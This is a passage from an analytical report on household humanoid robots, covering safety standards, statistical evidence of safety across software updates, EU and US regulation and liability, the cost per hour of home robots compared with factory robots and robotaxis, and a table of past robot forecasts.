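Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, argues that the revision doesn't go far enough. It covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement, according to a summary of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). His criticism about testing seems a little too harsh, since the draft has sections on verification and a companion document describes test methods. But each maker uses its own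 risk assessment to decide which of those tests to run and how severe to make them, as BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1* explains. Two makers could therefore both follow the guidance while using very different weights and dummies in their drop tests.

The force limits also need new data. A limit based on when healthy adults feel pain may be too high for a toddler or a frail 85-year-old, and researchers are unlikely to repeat the Mainz experiment on toddlers. An ISO working group is studying biomechanical data for contact between people and robots. According to another ISO draft, on requirements common to industrial and service robots, users of service robots may be of any age or ability.

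Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook untrained users and robots that have to balance.

### Cutting the power makes a walking robot fall

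An emergency stop on a bolted-down robot arm can cut the power to its motors and apply its brakes. The arm stays where it is, so the person who pressed the button doesn't need to trust the software that caused the problem.

A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If its joints go limp when its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, it could fall in as little as 0.4 seconds. If the joints lock and it topples from a slight lean, the fall takes a little over a second, which still gives a toddler little time to move.

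A robot arm that bumps a person at the chest limit in ISO/TS 15066 puts about 1.6 joules of energy into the body. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.8 metres releases about 235 joules when it falls, roughly 150 times as much. Not all of that energy would go into a person underneath, but weak motors would not reduce it.

A walking robot could instead kneel or sit down before its motors switch off. This is probably the best response to many faults, but it requires the sensors, joints and balance software to keep working during the emergency. If the balance software caused the emergency, the robot may have no safe way to stop. A heavy wheeled base avoids most of this problem, although the robot can still tip over at the top of the stairs.

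Existing safety standards left a gap, according to ISO's proposal for a new one, ISO 25785-1. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Work on the new standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which sells robot components and takes part in the working group. By June 2026 the document had reached the committee-draft stage, with at least one more round of drafting and voting to go.

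The new standard won't apply to homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. The new standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. Agility Robotics, which helped write the draft, sees the standard as a step towards rules for the home. The company argues that a shared standard would also let insurers check whether a new robot complies.

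The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) includes a chapter on risks unique to humanoids, which standards bodies are expected to use as a starting point. China has approved its first six national humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 家电网, a Chinese trade site. Five set technical requirements and one covers testing in simulation. Simulated tests are easy to repeat, but they are least accurate at modelling contact, which would cause most injuries from household robots. China has also proposed creating at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

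### Three million hours without an injury

Agility defines safety as a risk of human injury that has been calculated and that outsiders have checked. Meeting this definition is difficult because serious injuries should be rare, and it takes a lot of experience to show that something is rare.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how many miles of test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra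 and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before the cars go on sale.

The calculation is simple. If serious accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If this chance is below 5%, a run without accidents is good evidence that the true rate is below λ. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

By the rule of three, a maker needs 3 million hours without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that its household robot causes fewer than one per million hours. A thousand robots, each used for an hour a day, accumulate 365,000 hours a year, so this takes a little over eight years. If one serious injury happens during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 13 years.

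A fleet of 100,000 robots would log 3 million hours in only a month, but the maker would already have put an unproven machine in 100,000 homes. Existing humanoids don't help much either, because they are different machines running different policies, so one maker can't use another's hours. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics. If all of them worked an hour a day in homes, they would take 14 months to supply 3 million hours.

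The test hours also have to include situations in which people could be hurt. Hours spent folding towels in an empty house provide little evidence about collisions. If a toddler is home for only a tenth of the time, 3 million hours without an injury include only 300,000 with a toddler present. They support a limit of one injury per 100,000 hours with a toddler present, which is ten times weaker than the limit for all hours combined. Even a very long trial in the homes of young engineers could miss the people most at risk.

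The public would probably not accept one serious injury per million hours from a machine that does household chores. If a million robots were each used for an hour a day, that rate would mean one serious injury every day on average. The target does look strict compared with human driving. At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, driving at 25 miles an hour leads to about 19 reported injuries and 0.27 deaths per million hours, although the comparison is rough because many of those injuries are minor.

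Nobody has a good human injury rate to compare household robots against, because people don't record how many hours they spend carrying pans or how often they scald a child while doing it. A robot might also take over a chore that was already very safe, such as folding towels, and people won't accept much risk of broken bones to save an hour of that work.

### What an update does to the count

Suppose a maker sends its 1,000 robots a new policy every month. On the strictest view, the count of hours restarts at zero with each update. Each version then gets only 30,000 hours of use, and a month without injuries shows only that the injury rate is below one per 10,000 hours. That limit is 100 times weaker than the target, so the maker could send monthly updates for decades without ever showing that its robots meet the target.

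Safety evidence becomes harder to collect the more a robot learns in its own home. If each home has its own policy, one robot used for an hour a day would need about 8,200 years to supply 3 million hours of use. If the policy changes every night, each version gets only an hour of use.

Discarding all the hours a robot logged before an update would be too strict, though, because the new version usually has the same body and most of the same behaviour. The old hours are useful evidence if updates rarely make the robot more dangerous. Waymo's cars have driven over 270 million miles in total, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. Their software changed many times in that period, yet few people would dismiss all the miles driven before the latest release.

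Suppose each update has a 1% chance of making serious injuries ten times as likely. The expected injury rate after one update rises by only 9%, so most of the old evidence still applies. But with monthly updates, the chance of releasing at least one bad version within a year is about 11%. The maker therefore has to show both that its current version is safe and that its process catches bad versions.

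Counting near misses can help a maker detect an unsafe update sooner, because they happen more often than injuries. If a robot drops something heavy near a person once every 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work an hour a day would record about 30 such drops a month. The maker would be able to notice within weeks if an update doubled that number. The maker could also send each version to a small group of homes first, and test it on recordings of situations that earlier versions handled badly.

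But near misses predict injuries only if the link between them stays the same. A new policy might make a robot grip harder, so that it drops fewer pans but is more likely to crush a finger. Retraining can also erase old skills, so after a month of practising laundry, a robot might be worse at noticing a child behind the oven door. Fleet learning is therefore much easier to justify than learning separately in each home, because every robot running the same version adds to that version's safety record.

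### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

A maker can reply that it doesn't need a new safety record for each policy, because the hardware prevents serious harm. If the motors are too weak to break a bone, they will still be too weak after an update. A separate controller, running simple software that never learns, can also cap the arm's speed. The maker could then test these limits once and change the policy as often as it liked.

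This is the best answer to the problem of updates and a good reason to make household robots light and slow, but it works much better against some dangers than others.

| Danger | Does a cap on motor force and speed limit the harm? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The arm bumps an adult | Mostly | Padding |
| The hand traps a child's finger | Partly, since adult limits may be too high | Lower limits and no gaps at the joints |
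| The robot falls on someone | Hardly, since gravity supplies the energy | A lighter body or a wheeled base |
| The robot spills boiling water or turns with a knife | Only partly | Keeping it away from hot liquids and blades |
| The robot leaves a burner on or a toy on the stairs | No | Restricting its chores, or appliances that switch themselves off |

The dangers in the lower half of the table depend on what the robot decides to do, so an update can make them worse even if every joint stays within its limits. A maker can still deal with many of them by restricting the operating domain. A robot that only folds laundry, rolls on a heavy base and can't reach the cooker could probably learn a lot on the job without much added risk, but it couldn't do the cooking.

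### What European law requires of machines that change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, as EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, confirms. In the recitals, the EU mentions machinery that can learn new actions and work in unstructured environments, and asks makers to allow for consumers' lack of expertise.

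The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of them involve "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A policy that decides how to fold a towel probably doesn't qualify if a separate controller limits the arm's force. A network that spots children and slows the robot does, and a learned controller that keeps a humanoid from falling on people arguably does too.

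The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or any system that learned its behaviour in training. Intertek (2025) favours the broader reading, arguing that a trained network can be unpredictable even after its parameters are frozen. Intertek sells testing services, so it would gain business if this reading prevailed. Its point about unpredictability is sound, but "self-evolving" is an odd description of a network that never changes. A cautious maker would plan for the broader reading and keep learned software out of safety functions where possible.

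The rules are lenient towards updates that the manufacturer plans for. A "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment, is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a risk in a way that calls for significant new protective measures. A monthly policy update that the manufacturer announced from the start would usually not count, but the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

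This assessment is hard to write for a robot that will learn chores nobody has chosen yet. Under the regulation's Annex III, self-evolving control systems also must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Compliance is easy to check if the task is defined as "folds laundry in the utility room", but would be nearly impossible to check if it were defined as "helps around the house".

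It is unclear whether the EU's Machinery Regulation covers household robots. It excludes domestic household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and most home robots count as radio equipment because they have Wi-Fi. A robot vacuum fits this exclusion fairly clearly, but it is much less clear that a humanoid that walks upstairs is a "household appliance". The draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex that links it to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expect the regulation to cover at least some service robots.

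In July 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery out of the Act's direct rules for high-risk AI. The EU will instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them. Until then, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), makers still have to assess risks against current technical standards and should follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

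A robot that counts as a household appliance might avoid much of this. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products apply when the product needs an outside assessment, and under the Digital Omnibus, an assessment needed only for radio interference doesn't count. On that reading, a humanoid in a home could face lighter checks than the same humanoid in a factory.

### Paying for harm after an update

Liability law applies after an injury, so it can deal with changes that nobody assessed in advance. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Makers can normally escape liability if a defect appeared only after the product left their control. They lose that defence if the defect came from a software update they controlled or from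 their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts also have to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

This should make manufacturers careful about how their robots learn in homes. If a robot teaches itself to carry knives point-first, the manufacturer can't simply blame what happened in the customer's kitchen. It might still be hard to determine which version of the policy was running and what the robot sensed, so a manufacturer that frequently updates its robots has good reason to keep detailed logs. Those logs also record family life, and the family may want them deleted.

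The United States does not generally require approval before a household robot goes on sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must promptly tell the federal regulator if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the regulator can seek a recall. Injured customers can sue under state law, but states differ on how they treat software and later updates. The American system lets makers start sooner but relies more on someone noticing the harm. With 1,000 robots in homes, each running an hour a day, a fault that injures someone once per million hours of operation would take almost three years on average to cause its first injury.

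### Who counts the injuries

Factory injuries are better documented than household ones, though the records are far from complete. US employers must report deaths, amputations, losses of an eye and hospital admissions. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and finger amputations and fractures were especially common in these accidents. Mobile robots caused the other 23. The reports leave out minor injuries and many accidents in states that run their own safety programmes. They also don't include the hours people spent near robots, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate per hour.

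There seems to be no official count of injuries from household robots with arms, in the US or elsewhere. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries from consumer products by sampling hospital emergency departments. This can detect a common problem with ladders or cookers, but a few thousand robots would probably cause too few hospital visits to show up in the sample. If a robot left a toy on the stairs and someone tripped over it, the hospital might also record a fall on stairs without mentioning the robot.

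The EU has a similar gap. When the Commission decides which machines need stricter assessment, it has to consider past accidents, serious close calls and at least four years of injury data, from sources including the European Injury Database and statistics on accidents at work. Household robots with arms haven't been in use long enough to produce that evidence. But the regulation allows stricter assessment of new technologies where the risk is serious and existing methods of assessing it are uncertain, so the Commission wouldn't have to wait until many injuries had been recorded.

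Robot makers could supply much of the missing safety evidence themselves. For each version of the policy, they could publish the hours it ran near people, how many of those hours were near children, and every injury, fall, emergency stop and rescue by a human operator. Not all car companies volunteered their crash data, so regulators had to require it. A similar rule for household robots would take little effort to introduce now, while there are few makers and few robots.

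## Cost calculations for a factory robot, a robotaxi and a home robot

Even a safe and capable household robot has to be worth what it costs. An hour's worth of chores from one could easily cost over $90 today, compared with about $5 for an hour's work from a factory robot. The home robot's work costs more, despite its much lower purchase price, because the robot stands idle most of the day, works slowly and needs a lot of human help. The need for human help is probably the hardest of these problems to solve.

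### One formula for three machines

The same formula works for a factory robot, a driverless taxi and a home robot:

C = (M + H) / s

M is the cost of the machine per hour of use, including purchase, installation and upkeep. H is the cost of human help during that hour, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person's. C is the cost of a human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of work a person would do in an hour.

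A $20,000 robot that lasts three years would cost a family about $18 an hour if they used it for an hour a day, or 1,095 hours in total. A business that ran the same robot 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, would get 12,000 hours out of it at about $1.70 an hour. If the family's robot also needed a $25-an-hour operator half the time, each hour would cost another $12.50. If it also worked at a third of human speed, it would take three hours to do what a person does in one, at a total cost of about $92.

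| | Factory cell | Robotaxi | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, installed | $150,000 | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Hours of use | 40,000 over ten years | 17,400 over five years | 1,095 over three years |
| Machine cost per hour | $3.75 | $8.60 | $18.30 |
| Human help per hour | 3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of that help at $25 an hour | $1.25 | $1.50 | $12.50 |
| Speed relative to a person | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
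| Cost per human-equivalent hour | $5 | $10 | $92 |

The factory figures are assumptions. Engineers often estimate that a complete robot cell, including the gripper, fixtures, fence and programming, costs two or three times as much as the arm alone, so a $50,000 arm might cost $150,000 installed. Some warehouse robots cost more. Epoch AI estimates $300,000–500,000 for Stretch, which unloads boxes for Gap. Over five years at 4,000 hours a year, that price works out to $15–25 an hour, about the same as for a $20,000 robot that a family uses for an hour a day. But Stretch seems to work faster than a person and needs very little help.

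The taxi's hours come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reported in February that 3,000 cars were driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about nine and a half hours of driving a day for each car. The price of a car and the revenue from a ride are harder to determine, because Waymo's owner, Alphabet, combines Waymo's finances with those of other ventures in its reports. If a ride brings in $20, a car would earn about $40 per hour of driving, and the car and its remote help would cost $10 of that. The other $30 would have to pay for charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance and software development, so the table doesn't show that Waymo makes a profit.

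The table also leaves out upkeep. If repairs cost 10% of the purchase price each year, the home figure rises from $92 to $109. Heavy use also wears a robot out sooner. 1X rates the drives that move NEO's joints for two million cycles at normal load, according to its product page. A joint that moved once every three seconds would reach that limit in about 1,700 hours. That is over four years at an hour a day, or 104 days at 16 hours a day. Reaching the $1.70 figure would therefore take a more durable robot or many replacement parts.

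Failed chores also raise the cost. If the robot finishes two-thirds of its chores and the rest are worth nothing, each useful hour costs 50% more, or $138.

### Which input matters most

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the home example as it was.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $92 |
| The robot costs $10,000 | $65 |
| The robot is free | $38 |
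| The family uses it two hours a day | $65 |
| A business uses it 16 hours a day, 250 days a year | $43 |
| It needs an operator a tenth of the time | $62 |
| It needs no operator | $55 |
| The operator costs $2 an hour | $58 |
| It works at two-thirds of human speed | $46 |
| It works at human speed | $31 |
| It works at a tenth of human speed | $308 |

Speed has the largest effect because doubling it halves the whole cost, while changing any other input affects only part of it. The effects of improvements also multiply when combined. A robot that worked two hours a day at two-thirds of human speed, and needed an operator a quarter of the time, would cost $23.

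The $2 wage is unlikely for NEO's operators. People online guessed at such wages when 1X launched the robot, but TBPN Digest (2025) reports that its remote experts are 1X employees in the United States.

The robot in the example also uses more labour than it saves. It takes three hours to do chores that a person could do in one, and an operator steers it for an hour and a half of that time. A robot saves labour only if the fraction of time it needs an operator is smaller than its speed as a fraction of a person's. At a third of human speed, it has to work without an operator for more than two-thirds of the time.

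### When nobody is waiting

Epoch AI's point that a slow robot can work while its owner is out changes the calculation considerably.

The $92 figure assumes that the robot stops after an hour. But the robot costs the family as much idle as working, so they might as well let it run for three hours to finish the chores a person could do in one. The purchase price then comes to about $6 per hour of running, or $18 per human-equivalent hour, the same as for a robot that works at human speed for one hour a day. Slowness adds nothing to the cost of the machine as long as the robot has spare time and doesn't wear out.

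Slowness still raises the cost of the operator, who is paid for every minute of steering. The three-hour robot costs $56 per human-equivalent hour with an operator half the time, $26 with an operator a tenth of the time, and $18 with no operator. So for a robot working in an empty house, cost depends more on the amount of human help than on speed.

NEO's battery wouldn't prevent this. 1X lists a four-hour running time and a quick charge that takes six minutes for each hour of use. The kind of chore is a bigger limitation. A robot can spend all afternoon on towels, but it has to finish dinner on time, and few people want a robot vacuuming at night.

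At least one service, Tau Robotics, requires an adult to stay for the whole cleaning visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The adult can do something else but can't be at work. Until robots are safe enough to leave alone, owners will get only part of the benefit that Epoch AI describes.

### How much human help each machine needs

Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The cars need more help per hour of driving than this ratio suggests, because they don't drive all day. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week. If the cars drive for 200,000 hours a week, they need one hour of staff time for every 17 hours of driving, or about three and a half minutes per hour. At $25 an hour, remote help would cost about 74 cents a ride. The true figure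 is probably lower, since about half the agents work in the Philippines.

The agents can look after so many cars because they don't drive them. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that a car sends a question, such as how to get around an obstacle, and keeps driving while it waits. An agent usually spends seconds on a request, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. At $25 an hour, ten seconds of advice costs about seven cents, while steering a robot through a ten-minute chore costs over $4.

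Even brief advice can cause errors, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report also found that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the senator wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo says that requests for remote help per mile have fallen substantially, but it keeps the numbers confidential. The number of remote agents is therefore the best public evidence of how much human work the cars need, although it leaves out mechanics, cleaners and other local staff.

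Other robotaxi companies have needed more people. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. That is 20 minutes of staff time for each hour a car operates, nearly six times Waymo's figure. China has since loosened the rule.

Home robots need far more human help than any of these cars. Tau's cleaners and NEO in Expert Mode both need an operator for all 60 minutes of each working hour. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before its launch, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025). No home-robot company has published a figure like Waymo's for a service in use.

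Suppose a $20,000 home robot took three hours to do chores that take a person one. If it needed only as much help as a Waymo car, three and a half minutes per hour, it would cost about $23 per human-equivalent hour. To reach that cost, makers will probably have to let operators advise the robot instead of steering it. An operator could then say which cupboard the bowls go in and leave the robot to put them away.

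An operator also costs more than the hourly wage. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote operators typically work seven and a half hours at their screens, plus two 15-minute breaks and lunch. If Tesla pays for the 15-minute breaks, a $25 wage comes to about $27 per hour at the screen, before tax, training and supervision.

### What home robots and human cleaners cost now

1X also offers NEO for rent at $499 a month, though rental robots will ship later. Merritt adds that renters have to commit to six months, which would cost $2,994. The rent would take about 40 months to reach the $20,000 purchase price, so renting for three years is cheaper than buying. Renting also protects the customer if the robot turns out to be useless or a better one comes out.

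At $25 an hour, the monthly rent of $499 would pay for about 20 hours of an operator's time, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot. If 1X includes Expert Mode in the rent, a customer who uses it every day for laundry and dishes could easily cost the company more than they pay.

Tau charges $30 an hour (€26 in Euronews' conversion) and usually sends two robots. If that price covers both, Tau can pay each operator at most $15 an hour without losing money on wages alone. San Francisco's minimum wage is over $19. Tau also has to pay for the robots, the minivan and travel time, so the current price is very likely below cost unless its operators work somewhere with much lower wages.

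The $30 hourly price works out to $45 per hour of human work, because two robots that each work at a third of human speed do only 40 minutes of human work in an hour. A rival service charges a flat $150 per clean, whatever the size of the apartment, so the customer doesn't pay more when the robot is slow. Its founder, Frishberg, compares this with $150–300 for an average cleaning service in San Francisco.

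In the United States, a professional cleaner costs $175 a visit on average, and up to $750 for a very large house, according to Epoch AI. If a $175 visit takes four hours, the customer pays about $44 an hour. The median wage of maids and housekeeping cleaners was around $16–17 an hour in 2024, according to US government statistics. The difference goes on travel, tax, supplies and the agency. A company that sends out robots would have many of the same expenses.

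Epoch AI calculates that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it completely replaced a weekly cleaner. At $175 each, 114 visits would cost about $20,000. If the family still needed a cleaner every other week for the bathroom and the stairs, the robot would take more than four years to pay for itself, longer than the three years assumed here.

### Who pays for the lessons

Teaching a robot also costs money, and a factory can spread that cost over far more work than a home can. Suppose it costs $10,000 to teach a robot one job. A factory that repeats the job a million times pays one cent per repetition. A family that runs its dishwasher once a day for three years would pay about $9 per load. If 10,000 such homes could share the training, the cost would fall to less than a tenth of a cent per load.

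Sharing lessons among robots makes teaching them worthwhile, but most of the benefit then goes to people other than the teacher. Suppose an owner spends an hour teaching the robot to open a stiff drawer, and this saves the owner ten seconds a day. The owner gets the hour back in about a year. If the lesson also saves one second a day in each of 10,000 other homes, those families save about 1,000 hours a year. Economists call this benefit to others a positive externality, and people usually provide too little of whatever produces one. Here, a sensible buyer might wait two years so that other families do the teaching.

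Driverless-taxi companies avoid this problem because they pay for the lessons and own the cars that benefit, while passengers pay only for the ride. Motional, one of the companies that replied to Senator Markey, says that the routes its remote staff review can become training data for the whole fleet and reduce the need for help later.

Early NEO customers pay full price and also let operators and cameras into their homes. They may still be getting a subsidy, because an hour of operator time every day for three years would cost about $27,000, more than the robot. GigaAI plans to lend its robots to families for free, which is a more obvious subsidy.

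A maker can estimate how large the subsidy has to be. In the $92 example, the robot costs about $31 for each hour it runs, and in that hour it does as much work as a person does in 20 minutes. If a family would pay Tau's rate of $30 for a full hour of work, that work is worth $10 to them. Someone else has to pay the remaining $21, or about $7,600 a year for each robot.

That might be a reasonable price for the data. An operator steers the robot for half of its hours, so the subsidy would buy steered recordings at about $42 an hour, which is less than such recordings sell for in China. Many of the recordings would repeatedly show the same family's towels, though, and some families would refuse to share theirs. But a maker that expects to sell 100,000 robots could afford to subsidise the first 1,000 and recover the money from later buyers, so it has little reason to charge early customers the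 full cost of teaching the robot.

### What people want done and what they would pay

Laundry folding and cleaning are the two chores that top the surveys, and Epoch AI thinks a robot that could do both by itself with over 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. That seems plausible for families who already spend about $9,100 a year on a weekly cleaner. Most families do their own cleaning, so a robot would save them time but no money.

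Asking people which chores they dislike also doesn't show what they would pay to avoid them. Orders are better evidence, but only if the customer has something to lose. The 10,000 people who ordered NEO in its first five days each paid a refundable deposit of $200, or 1% of the price. Someone who was merely curious could reasonably place an order on those terms. Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking deposits on the same terms for a two-legged home robot called Voxel, which it doesn't expect to deliver before 2028, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

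People who pay for a cleaning visit provide stronger evidence. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says the company is aiming partly at people who have rarely or never hired a cleaner, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. Koch argues that a lower price would increase demand for cleaning rather than just replace human cleaners. He could well be right at $30 an hour, but if that price is below cost, demand at that price doesn't show that people would pay enough to keep the service running.

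The chores Tau's robots do also don't quite match the ones people want done. According to PYMNTS, the robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the trash and clear light clutter. They don't handle medication or cash, and folding laundry isn't among the listed chores. A $400 robot vacuum already vacuums floors without an operator.

### Shared robots and cheaper hardware

One family doesn't have 16 hours of chores a day for a robot, but several families together might. A robot that worked six hours a day, 300 days a year, would cost about $3.70 an hour over three years, almost $15 an hour less than one that worked one hour a day.

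Transport can use up most of that saving. Suppose a driver who earns $25 an hour spends an hour delivering and collecting two robots. Tau's visits last an hour, according to Song's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026). For a visit of that length, the driver adds $12.50 to the cost of each robot-hour, compared with about $4 for a three-hour visit. A robot kept in an apartment building could take the lift between flats, which would avoid this cost, and work in the building's laundry room for the rest of the day.

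An opinion piece in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should make remote operation the business itself, with workers miles away steering robots in homes, hotels and care homes. The plan depends heavily on operators' wages. A shared robot that costs $3.70 an hour and works at a third of human speed can compete with a $30-an-hour cleaner only if its operator costs about $6 an hour or less. At full human speed, the operator could cost about $26 an hour. Companies could find operators for $6 an hour in poorer countries, but families might be less willing to let those workers see inside their homes.

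Cheaper hardware would lower the cost only modestly. Listed prices range from $13,500 for Unitree's G1 to $130,000 for Figure 03, according to Epoch AI. Unitree's larger H2 costs $29,900, according to *Media Monitor*. In the $92 example, replacing the $20,000 robot with one at the G1's price would lower the cost to $74, while using one at Figure 03's price would raise it to $394. Cheap humanoids exist, but these prices aren't evidence that they can do the same chores. The prices also don't show a steady decline, since Voxel's projected price for 2028 or later is $20,000, the same as NEO's in 2025.

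Even if a robot were free, operator pay alone would cost $38 for each hour's worth of human work if the robot worked at a third of human speed and needed an operator paid $25 an hour half the time. That is more than Tau charges for an hour of its service.

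## Past forecasts and how they turned out

Makers of home robots expect their robots to need less human help over time, and several have named a year when they will be ready. Companies that promised a new kind of robot by a certain year have usually been late, for factories, roads and homes alike. The older forecasts for home robots missed by the most, but few of the newer ones have reached their target dates. Forecasters with no product to sell did somewhat better, though one of the most careful expected driverless taxis eight years later than they arrived.

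### Twenty-six dated forecasts

Each forecast in the table has a date and a result that an outsider can at least roughly check. Most are well known, which biases the sample towards failure because missed promises get more attention than kept ones. The table is therefore better evidence of how forecasts go wrong than of how often they do. A forecaster counts as having a stake if they would build, sell or promote the thing they forecast.

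| Setting | Forecaster | Stake | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | General Motors, early 1980s | Yes | 14,000 robots by 1990 | GM cut its orders in 1986 |
| Factory | Foxconn, 2011 | Yes | A million robots by 2014 | Missed: about 40,000 in 2016 |
| Factory | Tesla, 2017 | Yes | 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Six months late |
| Factory | International Federation of Robotics, 2017 | Yes | 3.05 million robots in use by the end of 2020 | Right: 3.01 million |
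| Factory | International Federation of Robotics, 2018 | Yes | 630,000 robots installed in 2021 | Too high: about 520,000 |
| Road | Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Yes | Self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | Three years late, if cars with a safety driver don't count |
| Road | Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | Yes | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
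| Road | Ford, 2016 | Yes | Driverless cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Missed |
| Road | Waymo, 2018 | Yes | Enough cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | Missed: over 70,000 a day in late 2026 |
| Road | Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No | No driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Eight years too cautious |
| Road | Musk, 2019 | Yes | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed: none |
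| Road | Waymo, 2023 | Yes | Ten times as many weekly rides by summer 2024 | Met |
| Road | Waymo, for 2025 | Yes | Service in Austin and Atlanta | Met |
| Road | Musk, October 2025 | Yes | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Missed |
| Home | South Korean government, mid-2000s | Yes | A robot in every home by 2013 | Missed |
| Home | Japan Robot Association, by 2007 | Yes | Sales of personal robots above $50 billion a year by 2025 | Well short |
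| Home | Jibo, 2014 | Yes | A talking robot for the home in late 2015 | Almost two years late |
| Home | Seven Dreamers, 2015 | Yes | A laundry-folding machine on sale in 2017 | Never: bankrupt in 2019 |
| Home | Stanford study panel, 2016 | No | Research on robot arms applicable in homes around 2025 | About right |
| Home | Brooks, 2018 | No | No laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | Right |
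| Home | 65 experts in the UK and Japan, 2020–21 | No | 27% of time on domestic tasks automatable in five years | Probably too high |
| Home | Figure, February 2025 | Yes | First tests in homes in 2025 | Unclear |
| Home | 1X, March 2025 | Yes | Tests in at least a few hundred homes in 2025 | Apparently missed |
| Humanoid | Musk, 2021 | Yes | A prototype of Optimus in 2022 | Met |
| Humanoid | Musk, April 2024 | Yes | Optimus working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Missed |
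| Humanoid | Musk, April 2024 | Yes | Deliveries to other companies from 2025 | At least two years late |

Of the 22 forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome, four came true on time. Three predicted growth in something that already worked: more factory robots, ten times as many Waymo rides and two more Waymo cities. The fourth was for a prototype, which only had to work in a stage demonstration. Most of the failed forecasts were for something that had never been done or for even larger growth, such as Foxconn's hundredfold increase in robots in three years.

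### Factories had leaps that failed and growth that didn't

General Motors began the 1980s with a few hundred robots. It set up a robot company with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc and built highly automated plants, but at the one in Hamtramck, Michigan, the robots sometimes painted each other instead of the cars. A plant that GM ran with Toyota in Fremont, California, did better with less automation and better-organised work.

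Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had about 10,000 robots when its founder, Terry Gou, announced a plan to have a million. That would have equalled about two-thirds of the world's industrial robots in 2014. Two years after the plan's deadline, Foxconn had about 40,000 robots, or 4% of its target.

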